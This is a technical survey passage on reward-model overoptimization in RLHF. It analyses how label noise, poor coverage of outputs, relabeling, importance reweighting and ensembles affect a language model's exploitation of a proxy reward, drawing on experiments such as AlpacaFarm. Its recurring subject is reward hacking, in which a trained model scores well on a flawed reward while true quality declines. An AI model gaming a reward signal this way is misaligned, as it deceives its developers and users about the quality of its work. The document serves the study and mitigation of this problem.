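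Averaging several scores from the same judge removes only the noise that changes from one score to the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that in essay grading, sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, and that repeating a judge only gives a more precise estimate of a biased score. The remaining errors are the same in every score, though they can have many origins, including noise in the judge's own training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces such errors deliberately, building known biases into a rubric judge and observing how training comes to exploit them.

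## Experiments that add label noise

A downturn can occur even with error-free labels, but label noise could make it much worse. A simple test is to flip some labels at random and train reward models on the result. The strongest evidence that noise matters comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulation of human feedback. Best-of-$n$ kept improving as $n$ grew when the labels were reliable, but it improved at first and then got worse when a quarter of them were flipped.

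### Flipped labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions, and commercial language models, used in place of human annotators, chose the better answer in each pair. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model, trained further on these comparisons. The researchers measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the simulated annotators preferred the selected answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

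Two kinds of simulated annotator had no added noise. One was a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero, which gives nearly the same verdict every time. The other was a pool of 13 annotators built from three OpenAI models with different prompts. The win rate kept rising with $n$ when the labels came from either kind.

Dubois and colleagues then randomly flipped labels at rates of 17.5%, 25% and 35%. A downturn first appeared at 25%, and overoptimization generally got worse as the rate rose. Flipping GPT-4's labels also seemed to produce a downturn, but the effect was strongest with the pool.

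Labels from real people also produced a downturn, without artificial flips. Dubois and colleagues suspected that the variability of human judgments was partly responsible, so they measured how often a single verdict contradicts the majority of three others. The rate was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool, 35% for people and 43% for the pool with a quarter of its verdicts flipped. Only the two sources with the highest rates produced a downturn.

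This is suggestive, but the amount of noise is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose that each of the pool's verdicts has a 20% chance of going against its usual choice, whatever the pair. A single verdict would then contradict the majority of three others 26% of the time without flips and 43% of the time with 25% flips, which matches the measurements. With 17.5% flips, the rate would be about 39%, which is higher than the human rate, yet 17.5% flips produced no downturn in the simulation. The final simulator also resembles the human data partly by design, because Dubois and colleagues picked 25% as the lowest flip rate that produced a downturn.

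People also judged language models trained by reinforcement learning on simulated labels. Training on the pool's labels, with 25% of them flipped, gave a win rate of 43%, about the same as the 44% before training. Training on GPT-4's labels gave 50%. The noisy labels seem to have removed the benefit of training, but the two runs also used different simulated annotators, so the flips may not explain the whole gap.

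### Why reliable labels gave a downturn in one experiment but not the other

Gao and colleagues found a downturn without label noise. Their experiment differed from AlpacaFarm's in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | AlpacaFarm | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Reward-model parameters | 7 billion | 3 million to 3 billion |
| Candidates in best-of-$n$ | 1,024 by default | up to 60,000 |
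| KL divergence at that $n$ | 5.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Measure of quality | win rate against a fixed model | average gold reward |

AlpacaFarm's smaller dataset makes the conflict worse. Gao and colleagues found more overoptimization with fewer comparisons, so AlpacaFarm's reward models should have failed sooner.

Larger reward models tolerated more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and AlpacaFarm's reward model was more than twice the size of their largest, so size could help explain the difference in results. But the models come from different families, so parameter counts are only a rough guide.

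The range of $n$ tested could by itself explain the conflict. A curve of the form Gao and colleagues fitted can peak at about $n = 1{,}400$, and an experiment that stopped at 1,024 would show only a rise. If AlpacaFarm's noise-free curve was like this, the flipped labels moved an existing downturn to a smaller $n$, where the experiment could detect it. Running the noise-free condition with tens of thousands of candidates would test this.

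The evaluator also matters, because a win rate can rise while average quality falls. Suppose the fixed model's answers are worth 0. If half the selected answers are worth 1 and half −1, the win rate is 50% and the average is 0. If stronger selection gives 60% worth 1 and 40% worth −3, the win rate rises to 60% but the average falls to −0.6. AlpacaFarm's win rates also have standard errors of nearly 2 percentage points, large enough to hide a small decline.

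AlpacaFarm's language models also learned to write answers shorter than 300 tokens (words or word fragments), so they had less opportunity to produce the extremely long answers that Gao and colleagues used as their example of extrapolation failure.

### How much data a flipped label costs

Flipping labels has much the same effect as throwing data away. Suppose annotators prefer output A to output B with probability $q$, and someone then flips a fraction $f$ of the labels. The new probability $q'$ satisfies

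$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2f)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $f = 0.25$, the lean toward the better output is half as strong, and each label is at least as random as before. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so compensating for the flips takes at least $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons. The number needed is close to this minimum when $q$ is close to one half, and larger for lopsided pairs, where unflipped labels contain little randomness.

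| Labels flipped | Strength of the remaining signal | Most that 10,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 17.5% | 0.65 | 4,225 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 900 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. AlpacaFarm's downturn appeared when 25% of the labels were flipped, which leaves the equivalent of 2,500 comparisons or fewer. The similarity suggests that the flips were harmful in AlpacaFarm because the dataset was already small, though it could be a coincidence, since the models and tasks differ.

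A further experiment could separate random error from poor coverage by training reward models on two datasets, one with 10,000 comparisons and 25% of the labels flipped, the other with 2,500 unflipped comparisons. The first dataset contains 20,000 outputs and the second only 5,000. If both led to the same downturn, the extra coverage would have made no difference, and random error would be the likelier cause. If the smaller dataset did worse, coverage would matter too.

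### The same outputs judged by two gold reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, flipped labels in a dataset about ten times as large. They merged eight public collections into 112,400 comparisons and set aside 7,052. They made ten training sets from the rest, with different shares of flipped labels, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, for a total of 90 pairs. For each of 2,733 prompts, they selected from 1,280 candidate answers.

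When the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly dropped as optimization increased, even though the proxies were trained on flipped labels. This result may differ from AlpacaFarm's because of the amount of data. Even with 25% of labels flipped, about 105,000 comparisons can be as informative as 26,000 unflipped ones, which is more than AlpacaFarm had before any flipping.

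But when a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as the gold model, gold reward clearly declined for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominates in the first case and that more complex kinds of Goodhart contribute in the second.

The problem with this reading is that the gold reward model plays no part in choosing outputs in best-of-$n$, so a given proxy selects equally good answers whichever model counts as gold. If scores decline under one gold reward model but not the other, at least one of the two mismeasures how quality changes. The model trained on flipped labels may underrate good answers, or the model trained on unflipped labels may make the same errors as the proxies, since all ten models were trained from the same language model on largely the same comparisons. Human judgments of the selected answers could show which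 explanation is right.

The number of labels that differ between training sets does not explain the contrast either. Wen and colleagues nested their flips, so training sets with 15% and 30% of labels flipped would differ on 15% of labels, just as sets with 0% and 15% flipped do.

Under the normal model, a proxy's pairwise accuracy determines its shrinkage factor and therefore its expected shortfall. Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with the measured ratio of gold to proxy reward and found clear outliers, with some proxies of similar accuracy overoptimizing very differently. Across the 90 pairs, accuracy had a rank correlation with the share of the achievable gain that a proxy delivered of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

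How well a test predicted the outcome also depended on which pairs it included. The most informative tests for best-of-$n$ paired middling answers with poor ones, while those for reinforcement learning paired excellent answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger optimization in reinforcement learning, which pushes a language model further toward high-scoring outputs.

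### Peak gold reward with noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment on dataset size with noisy labels, in which the better output won with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Everything else stayed the same, including the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the test outputs.

Peak gold reward still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For best-of-$n$, this formula explained 95.1% of the variation with 0.6-billion-parameter proxies and 96.3% with 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, compared with 99.2% and 98.9% for error-free labels. For the smaller proxies, $\log M$ without the square root fit the noisy results slightly better. An idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results.

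The fitted curve is $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, and noise could lower both $a$ and $b$, and so the gold reward, without making the fit any worse. Each point on the curve is the highest gold reward at any $n$ up to 8,192, so the fits can't show whether noise makes the downturn come earlier or go deeper. The fits therefore don't contradict AlpacaFarm.

The theory also does not establish how much harm label noise does. In Aouad and colleagues' model, comparisons provide no information about outputs that were not compared, so the upper limit on the gain in gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Cleaning the labels would improve the choice among the compared outputs, but learning anything about the others requires new comparisons.

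This reasoning also holds for noisy labels, so the upper limit is the same with and without noise. That is not evidence that noise is harmless, because the limit would be the same even if every label were a coin toss, and the actual gain would then be zero.

Aouad and colleagues show that noisy labels can nearly reach the limit by considering a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs in which annotators compare every pair once. Ranking the outputs by their share of wins averages out the noise, and the loss shrinks to zero as the set grows. This guarantee is informative only for extremely large datasets. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has 774 outputs. If the noise scale equals $\sigma$, the standard deviation of gold reward, the proven upper bound on the loss exceeds $30{,}000\sigma$, although the best and worst of 774 outputs typically differ by only about $6\sigma$. The actual loss must be far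 smaller, but the proof does not show how small.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Developers who check only pairwise accuracy may not notice that their labels are noisy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but accuracy had already dropped at 30%, where the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, 13 kept at least 90%.

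Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model that keeps 90% of its peak accuracy loses more than 10% of its advantage over guessing. If accuracy falls from a peak of 80% to 72%, the advantage falls from 30 points to 22, a loss of over a quarter. Under the normal model, this drop lowers the shrinkage factor from 0.65 to 0.41, so error makes up 59% of a high proxy reward, up from 35%.

Accuracy holds up because random flips mostly make a reward model less confident without reversing its preferences. If 30% of labels are wrong, even a perfect output should win only 70% of its comparisons. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, this improved calibration, reducing the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086.

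Lower confidence means smaller score differences. If they all shrink by the same factor, best-of-$n$ selects the same outputs as before. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, the penalty is weighed against the proxy reward, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Dubois and colleagues settled on a penalty coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, and they attribute such differences to the scale of the scores. An experiment that adds noise but keeps the coefficient fixed therefore also changes how strongly the language model is optimized. Noise could look harmless in such an experiment only because the language model moved less from its starting point.

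### Noise can make extrapolation worse

Random error and extrapolation failure can also reinforce each other. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in simulated robotics, where the items compared are recorded movements, not texts. They began with error-free labels and 52,326 comparisons per task.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
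|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Without any label noise, the reward models were accurate on test comparisons, but robots trained on them failed far more often than robots trained on the true reward. The failures in the feeding and reaching tasks were extrapolation failures. In the feeding task, almost every training example showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon continues behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds that the training data did not contain.

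Tien and colleagues then tried four kinds of imperfect labels. The first flipped 10% of labels at random, and the second followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so that mistakes were more common on close pairs. The third gave slightly less weight to earlier parts of a movement, and the fourth skipped comparisons in which both movements were poor. The imperfect labels made the robots perform much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. With Bradley-Terry noise and skipped comparisons, it was at least as high as with perfect labels.

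To find where the noise did damage, they used EPIC, a measure that compares two reward functions over a chosen set of situations and ignores differences of scale. Reward models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those trained on perfect labels over the training data, but further from it over the situations that robots reached through reinforcement learning. Bradley-Terry noise also caused the robots to reach situations further from the training data.

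One plausible reason noise improved the fit in some places is that perfect labels show only which movement is better, whereas under the Bradley-Terry formula the frequency of mistakes also shows by how much. If annotators choose the better movement 55% of the time, the difference is small; if they choose it 95% of the time, the difference is large. The greater error away from the training data is easier to explain. Where examples are dense, many labels average out the mistakes. But the training data does little to constrain the weight of a property that barely varies in it, so a few wrong labels can give that property a spurious weight. This has little effect until optimization pushes the property to an extreme.

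The reward models were small networks with two hidden layers, and language models might respond differently to the same noise. But the result still matters for experiments that flip labels, because added noise may cause a downturn either directly, through random error, or by worsening the reward model's extrapolation. AlpacaFarm's flips can't distinguish between these causes, because Dubois and colleagues measured only the resulting win rate.

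### Random flips and human disagreement

A random flip is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one, but people rarely make mistakes that way. Shen and colleagues note that annotators agree less often when two answers are closer in quality. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that disagreement is also more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. In AlpacaFarm, some pairs of answers differed only in punctuation, and annotators marked the preferred answer as only slightly better in about 18% of their choices.

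The amount of noise in real datasets is hard to establish. Pan and colleagues used a program that flags probable labeling errors and estimated noise rates from 1.4% to 47.8% across five public datasets. The highest estimate, for a collection of human preferences called SHP, would mean, if accurate, that its labels are barely better than coin tosses. But the program may also be flagging correct labels that are hard to predict, so the estimate is not a direct measurement of human error.

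Mislabeling a pair does less harm when the two outputs are nearly equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators pick the worse output 47.5% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1, but only 5% when they differ by 3. Suppose reward differences between paired outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The formula then mislabels 32.5% of pairs, and choosing whichever output the label favors yields 52% of the gain that perfect labels would give. If the same share of labels were flipped uniformly at random, choosing this way would yield only 35%. Aouad and colleagues' 33.6% of altered labels may therefore have done less harm than an equal share of uniform flips.

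Uniform flips resemble the mistakes of an annotator who isn't paying attention. Dubois and colleagues removed one worker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. But it is probably unusual for every annotator in a dataset to make careless mistakes on a quarter of all pairs, however obvious the answer.

Uniform flips can also turn random mistakes into systematic error. With 25% of labels flipped, no output can be expected to win more than 75% of its comparisons, so the score gap between two compared answers is at most about $\log 3$, or 1.1, however much they differ in quality. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 0, 4, 8 and 20, and annotators compare the answer worth 4 with the one worth 0, the answer worth 8 with the one worth 4, and the answer worth 20 only with the one worth 0. With enough of these labels, a Bradley-Terry model that scores each answer separately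 would give them scores of about 0, 1.1, 2.1 and 1.1, ranking the best answer below the one worth 8.

If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons recover all four rewards exactly. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, the answer worth 8 gets a score of 2.1, because it is two steps above the worst answer, while the answer worth 20 gets only 1.1. Best-of-$n$ would then choose the answer worth 8 over the one worth 20, and collecting more of the same comparisons would not correct the mistake. Comparing all pairs equally often would restore the right order. The damage from uniform random flips therefore depends partly on which outputs annotators compare.

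## Experiments that change which outputs the reward model learns from

If extrapolation failure causes the downturn, developers should be able to delay or remove it by fitting the reward model to the language model's current outputs, even if the labels are no cleaner. In the answer-length example, true quality is $2L - L^2$, but the reward model is a straight line fitted to short answers. If we refit the line to answers whose lengths are spread evenly around some length $m$, its slope becomes $2 - 2m$, which is the rate at which true quality changes at $m$. The slope is positive below the best length of 1, zero at 1 and negative above it. A language model that changes its answer length in small steps, with a refit after each one, therefore reaches the best length and stays there, although no straight line can describe the whole curve.

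Refitting the reward model after one large step of optimization can fail. Suppose half of the training answers are the original short ones and half are best-of-1,000 winners with an average length of 2.25. The best-fitting line through both groups slopes downward, so best-of-$n$ would now pick the shortest answer available, whose quality is close to 0.

If the reward model's error is instead random and equally large everywhere, moving a fixed number of labels to new outputs would not change its size, so gold reward should start to fall at about the same point as before.

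### Reweighting the old comparisons

New comparisons change both the outputs in the training data and the number of labels. Ackermann and colleagues designed their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, to change only the first. It reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current language model would be likely to produce. For a comparison of outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, the importance weight is

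$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current language model and $\pi_0$ the starting one. If both outputs have become three times likelier, the comparison counts nine times as much when the reward model is fitted. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons of the current model's outputs. The developer needs no new outputs or labels, only the probability of each old output under the two language models.

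The first stage of training is ordinary reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model. After 100,000 sampled outputs, the developer computes the weights, retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, and continues training the language model against it. The KL penalty now measures distance from the language model at the start of the new stage, because that is where the new reward model should be accurate. The developer also resets the optimizer and the value function, a network that the reinforcement learning algorithm uses to predict rewards.

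Reweighting existing comparisons is a cleaner test of distribution shift than collecting new ones, because it adds no information that could average out random error. It even increases random error, since fewer comparisons carry most of the weight. If gold reward still improves, a likely reason is that the reward model fits better in the upweighted region.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, where each output is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary training, true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became inaccurate around the current outputs. With reweighting, training came within three stages close to the best achievable reward. The weights were at full strength here, so the experiment is good evidence that extrapolation failure caused this downturn.

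Full-strength weights are much harder to use with text. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

This quickly becomes a problem as the KL divergence grows. If the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is normally distributed across outputs, its variance at a KL divergence of $K$ nats is $2K$ for one output and $4K$ for a pair. $N$ weighted comparisons are then equivalent to only $e^{-4K}N$ equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 comparisons, and their language models moved tens of nats. Those comparisons would be equivalent to about 5,100 equally weighted ones at 1 nat and about two at 3 nats.

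For text, they therefore flattened the weights. They replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% starting-model and 10% current-model probability, so that no ratio could exceed 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and a comparison that has become a billion times less likely still has a weight of 0.98. They describe the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean over tokens, but a geometric mean over their 106-token chat answers would need an exponent of 0.005 to 0.01. With weights this close to 1, the retrained reward model fits practically the same objective as the first one.

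### Where the gains on text came from

The method still did considerably better than standard reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the comparisons without noise and later judged how often each language model's answers beat the reference answers. The table shows these win rates in percent.

| Task and language model | Before training | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
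|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs, across which the trained models' win rates had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The gains on summaries are too large to be chance, but the smaller gains on chat could be. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results, three stages raised the summary win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

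Most of the improvement seems to come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from correcting the reward model. In single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%, and resetting the value function and optimizer made almost no difference (60.0%). Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so the new reference point accounts for about nine tenths of the two-stage gain and two thirds of the three-stage gain. The remaining 1 to 4 points are hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

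The new reference point lets the language model move further from where it started. Gold reward rose when it did, but should have fallen if the original reward model had already been misleading at that distance. Standard training had apparently stalled because the penalty limited how far the language model could move, before errors in the reward model became the limit. Weakening the penalty also improved standard training, though not enough to match the full method.

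Other settings of the flattening exponent also give little evidence that the weights matter. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The gain doesn't grow with the strength of the correction, although greater variance could be hiding a benefit. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would help test whether the weights matter. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from something other than the correction, such as a second reward model making different random errors.

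### A prediction for repeated relabeling

The more common approach is to collect new comparisons of the current outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, to predict how much this should help. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gold reward is

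$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Relabeling therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The $\alpha$ term stays the same, which Gao and colleagues took to mean that relabeling doesn't reduce regressional error.

This prediction makes the curve for $k$ rounds a copy of the one-round curve, enlarged $k$ times in both directions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at 1.8 in one round and would peak at 7.2 in four. Adding more rounds could raise the peak without limit. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because it is unreliable at very short distances.

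The derivation makes two assumptions that the paper leaves for others to test. The first is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. But each round starts from a better language model, which probably has less room to improve, just as the paper's larger language model started with better outputs and gained less. The second is that the distances of successive rounds, measured as the square root of KL divergence, add up. This fits a single long training run, in which KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, but it may not hold if a new reward model changes the direction of training.

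Even a perfect match with the prediction would not show why relabeling works, because the derivation requires only that a new reward model starts a new curve. A new reward model would do this if it covered the current outputs better. It might also do this by making different random errors, because the language model would lose any advantage it had gained from the old errors.

### Four rounds of new comparisons

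In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of relabeling with AlpacaFarm's instructions. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against 70-million-parameter reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, they added comparisons of the latest language model's outputs on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

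When the reward model learned from only the first round's comparisons, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed with each round, but improvements were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

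Such diminishing returns don't match constant coefficients, although Wolf and colleagues did not fit Gao and colleagues' formula to their results, and restarting breaks its assumption that distances add up. A version closer to the formula continued each round from the previous language model. It did worst of all, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This result doesn't clearly refute the formula either, because the formula predicts that if one round goes far enough to end below its starting level, $k$ such rounds lose $k$ times as much. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the language model's outputs, which leaves later rounds little to work with, and a better reward model does not by itself undo that loss.

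The most direct evidence about the cause comes from varying how the training data was chosen. In the fourth round, the reward model could learn from only the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of similar size drawn from all four rounds, or all 4,000. All three prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Using only the latest 1,000 is the most informative case, because it used as many labels as the first round and changed only the outputs. Its success can't come from more data reducing random error, so it is good evidence that coverage mattered.

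Using all 4,000 comparisons was clearly better than either alternative, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues connect this to the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimization. Random error was probably large with 1,000 comparisons, which was too few for Gao and colleagues' reward models to do much better than chance. But the extra comparisons also widened coverage. A language model that restarts from the original one produces ordinary outputs before it reaches unusual ones, and a reward model trained only on the latest outputs has to extrapolate back to the ordinary ones. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, as we would expect if covering both kinds of output helps.

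Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the reward models from all four rounds, which should cancel some of their random error. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this did not significantly improve on using only the latest one. That could mean that random error wasn't the main problem, or that the older reward models' poor extrapolation offset the benefit. The result depends on reward model size, since averaging 160-million-parameter models came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

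Finally, they put the proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their distributions during training. In every round, the two distributions became more similar until the language model's outputs resembled the newly labeled ones, and then diverged again. The divergence was fastest in the first round. The timing suggests extrapolation failure, because the mismatch grew as the outputs became less like the labeled ones. However, this comparison can miss errors, because two reward functions can have identical score distributions while disagreeing about which outputs are good.

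### Updating the reward model at every step

Relabeling leaves the reward model fixed for thousands of training steps at a time. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead update it after every step, without new labels. Their reward model receives the text of an answer and the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing that answer. An added layer combines the two. The method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as a labeled comparison, and adjusts only the added layer and the final scoring layer. A second training term pushes the scores for each prompt further apart.

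The table shows win rates in percent for reinforcement learning with RLOO, a standard algorithm. The chat results are for LLaMA3-8B on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the summary results are for Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Fixed, after further training on labeled pairs | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Only the scoring layer updated at every step | 31.8 | 66.9 |
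| Full method with hidden states | 38.2 | 81.6 |

The improvement is substantial, but the method is unlikely to correct extrapolation failures the way new labels would. Its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if the reward model overrates overlong answers, an overlong answer wins the pair and the update reinforces the mistake. Updating only the scoring layer this way helped slightly on chat and hurt results on summaries. The useful information apparently comes from the hidden states, because replacing them with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%.

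Part of the benefit may also come from stronger optimization. Larger gaps between scores make the KL penalty relatively weaker, and the language models moved further from their starting point. Removing the pairwise comparisons and keeping only the term that spreads the scores still gave a chat win rate of 35.7%. But larger score gaps are probably not the full explanation, since the method helped about as much with GRPO, an algorithm that normally divides out the spread of the scores.

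Huang and colleagues conclude from higher win rates at greater KL divergence that their method makes the reward model harder to exploit. They did not track gold reward through training, so their results don't show whether a downturn came later or disappeared. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons also rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Those comparisons come from an existing dataset, not from the trained language model's outputs, so the higher accuracy could reflect a reduction in any kind of error.

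### Searching for outputs that the reward model overrates

Developers can also search for the reward model's mistakes and add them to its training data. Suppose again that one in 100,000 outputs restates the question at length, and that the reward model overrates these outputs so much that they win whenever they appear. A thousand random comparisons contain 2,000 outputs, so there is a 2% chance that they include even one of these. If the developer runs best-of-10,000 on 1,000 prompts and labels each winner against an ordinary output, about 95 of the comparisons will include one. Both methods use 1,000 labels, but the search also requires the reward model to score 10 million outputs.

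Such a search finds random errors as well as systematic ones. Some of the outputs it finds are ordinary ones whose scores happen to be much too high, and labeling them corrects those errors too. If this kind of training works, it would therefore show that the reward model was wrong about its highest-scoring outputs, which both explanations predict.

The labels have to come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Their survey also describes Adversarial Reward Auditing, a method by Beigi and colleagues that trains a second network on the reward model's internal representations to recognize when the language model has earned a high score by exploiting a flaw. This network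 can flag exploitation even when the score itself looks normal, but its accuracy is limited by the examples of exploitation it learned from.

### Fresh outputs or simply more labels

Most relabeling experiments can't separate the two explanations because new comparisons of current outputs also increase the total number of comparisons. In the normal model, suppose a reward model has a shrinkage factor of 0.5 and four times as many labels reduce the error variance to a quarter. The shrinkage factor then rises to 0.8, and the expected gold reward from best-of-100 improves by about a quarter, from 1.77 to 2.24, even if every new label is on the same kind of output as before.

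The natural control is to train two copies of the reward model on equal numbers of additional labels, one on outputs from the starting language model and the other on outputs from the current one. The prompts, the source of the labels and the number of training steps stay the same, and both optimization runs restart from the same language model. If the two runs reached the same gold reward, more data would explain the benefit of relabeling. If the run that used labels on current outputs reached a much higher gold reward, the difference would come from which outputs were labeled.

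Wolf and colleagues ran part of this control when they replaced old comparisons with an equal number of new ones. None of their runs added labels on old outputs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of pooling all four rounds came from extra data alone. Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels on old outputs but did not label new ones. Combining the two studies doesn't answer the question, because their models, datasets and training settings differ too much.

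The full control would still leave one ambiguity, because labels on current outputs can do better even when all the error is random. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs are of a rare, slightly worse kind, and the reward model's error on them is random but ten times as large. Best-of-1,000 gives a gold reward of 1.16. Doubling the number of labels by labeling more outputs from the starting model would raise this to about 2.3, if error variance on each kind of output is inversely proportional to the number of labels on that kind. Using the added labels on winners of best-of-1,000 instead would raise it to about 3.1, since more than half of those winners are rare outputs.

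Comparing equal numbers of labels on old and new outputs can therefore show that coverage matters, but not whether the errors in the thinly covered region are random or systematic. To find out, an experimenter could keep adding labels on old outputs. Enough of them would remove the downturn at $n = 1{,}000$ in this example, but no number would remove the downturn caused by fitting a straight line to short answers.

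## What disagreement between reward models reveals

Training several reward models and seeing which errors they share is a cheaper way to tell random error from systematic error than adding labels until a downturn disappears. If a few wrong labels happened to favor long answers, a second reward model trained on different labels should not make the same mistake. If the mistake comes from the kind of outputs in the data, or from the limits of the network, both reward models should make it. However, reward models can also share chance errors, depending on what their training had in common.

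### Shared and independent error

Suppose that $K$ reward models score the same output, and that the score from model $k$ is

$$\text{proxy}_k = \text{gold} + c + u_k$$

where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_k$ is specific to model $k$. If the specific errors are independent of each other and of $c$, averaging the scores leaves $c$ untouched and divides the variance of the rest by $K$:

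$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}$$

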